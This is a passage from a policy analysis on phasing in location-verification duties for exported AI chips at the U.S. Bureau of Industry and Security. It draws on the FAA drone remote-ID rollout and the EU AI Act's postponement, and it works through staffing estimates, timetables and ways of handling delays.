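The police were not ready either. Three months after full enforcement began, GAO's *Drones* (2024) reported that the police agencies it contacted knew little about remote identification or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was still building the system to connect a drone's signal to its owner's registration and had no timetable for releasing it. GAO did not record the system as complete until January 2026, more than two years after the operators' original deadline. BIS could make the same mistake if chips began answering pings before anyone had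 trained staff to read the results.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 with later compliance dates. Bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and duties for makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, applied from August 2025. The strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were due in August 2026.

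The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties six days before the first of them were due to apply. The European Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. Companies spent the eight months in between preparing for a deadline that might be postponed. The law moved the date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (FEDIL lists both changes).

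Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes one aim of the amendment as dealing with "acknowledged implementation challenges". The Commission pointed to late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up their authorities. Lobbying also played a part, since Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. These causes are hard to separate because the missing standards were the companies' best argument.

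The duties for general-purpose models kept their dates. The Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, so model providers had a period of reporting before they could be penalised. Enforcement was also simpler to organise, because one central office supervises a small number of companies, while the high-risk duties depend on authorities in 27 countries. There are also few chip designers, which is a reason to place the first technical duties on them.

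### How many alerts BIS could investigate

BIS would enforce a location duty with a small staff. Its enforcement unit had 299 positions, 25 officials overseas and a budget of $122 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Kessler. The administration has asked Congress for 669 positions, 65 officials overseas and $301 million in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) put the average agent's existing workload at 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents carry at comparable agencies.

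A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many alerts BIS could handle:

alerts resolved per year = staff × working hours per year ÷ hours per alert

Suppose BIS assigns a tenth of its enforcement positions, or 30 people, to alerts. If each person works 1,600 hours a year after leave and training, and an alert takes two hours, they can resolve 24,000 alerts a year, or about 460 a week. The earlier example of a million chips produced 1,040 alerts a week, more than twice what they could resolve. With 669 positions, a tenth would be 67 people, who could resolve about 1,030 a week and almost keep up.

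BIS's capacity for visits abroad is a tighter limit. If each of its 25 overseas officials visited two data centres a month on top of other work, BIS could make about 12 visits a week, enough for one alert in 90. With 65 officials, it could make 30 a week. BIS would still have to settle nearly all alerts remotely or rely on local inspectors and private auditors. Avellar favours accredited auditors but notes that no accreditation system exists yet.

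BIS cannot count on the larger budget. The Senate's proposal would give the whole agency $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). The administration requested $450 million, and the 2026 budget was $235 million. The bill was still a committee draft on 12 November 2026. Even approved money can be withheld, as it was in March 2025, when the White House budget office held back $20 million, or 10.5 percent of BIS's budget, according to senators quoted in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. BIS should therefore base the date for full enforcement on the staff it has hired.

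### A worked schedule for location verification

In this hypothetical schedule, month 1 begins when Congress passes the law. The engineering times are the ones used earlier, and the thresholds are illustrative.

| Months | Stage | Owner | Readiness test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ping specification | BIS and chip designers | Engineers at two companies can build from the text | Start with a basic ping and add precision later |
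| 1–3 | Register of serial numbers and owners | Exporters | 95% of a random sample matches shipping papers | BIS uses export filings while firms correct errors |
| 3–6 | Landmark network | Independent contractor | Two servers near each pilot site work for 30 days | Rent cloud servers |
| 3–8 | Firmware | Each chip designer | Hired attackers cannot forge a reply | Inspections for that designer's chips |
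| 3–11 | Reporting system | BIS | Staff clear a simulated week of alerts in a week | Accept reports from high-risk sites only |
| 3–11 | Accreditation of auditors | BIS | Auditors spot replica servers at test sites | Accept attestations from established American buyers |
| From 12 | Location checks by any approved method on new exports to high-risk countries | Exporters | Auditors are available for the next three months of shipments | Delay licences for buyers that nobody can check |
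| 9–14 | Pilot at home and in two partner countries | BIS and host governments | The pilot meets its published pass criteria | One retest, then inspections |
| 15–16 | Final ping standard | BIS | Firms have the text two months before the duty | Keep the month-12 duty |
| From 19 | Pings on new exports to high-risk countries, with notices but no fines for honest mistakes | Exporters and data centres | 95% of chips respond in a trial during month 18 | Start with the chip models that are ready |
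| 19–30 | Updates to the installed base | Data-centre operators | 80% of chips with known owners respond | Inspections, and no new licences for owners who refuse |
| From 25 | Pings on new exports to all countries, and fines | BIS | Staff resolve alerts within five working days | Add countries in smaller groups |

Exporters would have to check chip locations from month 12, which would meet the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline. They could start with audits rather than wait for pings. From the same month, every chip they exported to a high-risk country would have to be able to accept the ping update, so buyers could not stockpile chips that would never need the update.

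The pilot needs both landmarks and firmware. The firmware takes two months longer, so the landmark contractor has two months to spare. The reporting system is ready three months after the pilot begins. Engineers would run technical tests during those three months, and BIS staff would then start handling real alerts.

Two months between the final standard and the start of the duty should be enough, because the chip designers would already have firmware running in the pilot and should only need to change a setting. Drone makers had a harder task under the FAA's rule, since they had to design products in 36 days. If the pilot revealed a flaw that required new firmware, BIS would have to keep using inspections for the affected chips.

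### The same schedule with a late landmark network

Now suppose the contractor can't get permission to install servers in several countries, and the network is ready six months late.

| Milestone | As planned | Landmarks six months late |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark network ready | End of month 6 | End of month 12 |
| Location checks by any approved method | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Pilot | Months 9–14 | Months 13–18 |
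| Final ping standard | End of month 16 | End of month 20 |
| Pings on new exports to high-risk countries | Month 19 | Month 23 |
| Pings on all new exports, and fines | Month 25 | Month 29 |
| Installed base updated | End of month 30 | End of month 34 |

A six-month delay moves the later dates by four months, because the contractor had two months to spare. The designers had no spare time, so each month of firmware delay would delay the pilot by a month.

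If Northmoor sends all its chips to high-risk countries, it ships 4,000 more of them under audits instead of pings. Audits cost more than pings and may catch fewer diverted chips, but a schedule that relied only on pings would leave all 4,000 unchecked.

If BIS kept month 19, the duty would begin immediately after the pilot, before BIS had written the final standard, and exporters would be in a worse position than the drone makers were.

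Renting servers could avoid nearly all the delay. Two landmarks at each of 20 pilot sites would require at most 40 machines, which would cost about $1 million a year at the IAPS estimate of $25,000 each. The pilot could start in month 9, and the permanent network would still be ready six months before the general ping duty. BIS would have to repeat some tests on the permanent servers, because their connections would differ. It should also avoid renting landmarks from a company whose own data centres are in the pilot, since that company could falsify the reply times.

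### Early signs that a date will slip

The drone and EU deadlines gave warnings months in advance. BIS could look for similar signs.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Warning level in the chip schedule |
|---|---|---|
| No accepted standard | Drones: accepted 36 days before the deadline | No usable specification by month 3 |
| Firms cannot get equipment | Drones: scarce modules and firmware problems | Landmark contract unsigned by month 4, or firmware not in testing by month 6 |
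| Applications arrive faster than staff decide them | Drones: 412 approvals and 1,206 applications waiting | The queue for auditors or licences grows for two months |
| The users of the data are not ready | Drones: police had little knowledge of the system | Alert staff not hired by month 8 |
| A formal proposal to postpone | EU AI Act: eight months before the deadline | Any bill or draft rule that would move the date |

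Questions from firms are another indicator that is easy to track. The FAA's drone support centre received more than 380 in the 60 days before its September 2023 policy, mostly about the deadline and the shortage of modules. Better guidance may be enough if most exporters ask BIS how to fill in a form, but if they ask where to find an auditor, they are at risk of missing the deadline.

BIS should also set a date for acting on these signs. The FAA announced its two periods of enforcement discretion eight and four days before the deadlines, after firms that took the dates seriously had already spent money to comply. BIS could commit to confirming or changing each compliance date 90 days in advance. For the ping duty in month 19, it would decide at the end of month 15, after the pilot but while the standard was still a draft.

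### Extending, starting in part or waiving

If BIS expects to miss a date, it could let the deadline move automatically. For example, pings might become compulsory six months after the landmark network passes its test. Firms would never have to do something impossible, and nobody would need to negotiate a new date. But an automatic extension is dangerous if the firms that benefit can cause it. A designer that disliked the rule could delay its firmware and gain more time for everyone. The extension should therefore depend only on work the government controls, and it should have a limit. The container-scanning deadline, which officials could extend two years at a time, shows how easily repeated extensions can replace a duty.

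With a partial start, the compliance date still applies to every company that can meet it. In month 19, BIS could require pings for chip models with working firmware and continue inspections for the others. Smugglers would look for the models exempt from pings, and a company that had finished on time might complain that its slower competitor faced less scrutiny. BIS could address both problems by requiring frequent audits at the slower company's expense.

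Waivers suit unusual cases, such as a data centre that has no outside connection for security reasons. They work badly for a general shortage, because staff have to decide each application separately. When thousands of people need individual approval at once, a backlog can build up, as happened with the FAA's special flying areas. Large firms with experienced lawyers would also tend to apply first. A waiver of the whole duty, which the Chip Security Act would allow, would remove even the checks that were working.

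If the landmark network is late, BIS should first try a partial start, in which it rents servers for the pilot, keeps the month-12 duty and gives waivers only to sites where no approved method works. If it still can't start the pilot on time, it could extend the ping date once, by up to six months, which would cover the four-month delay in the second run.
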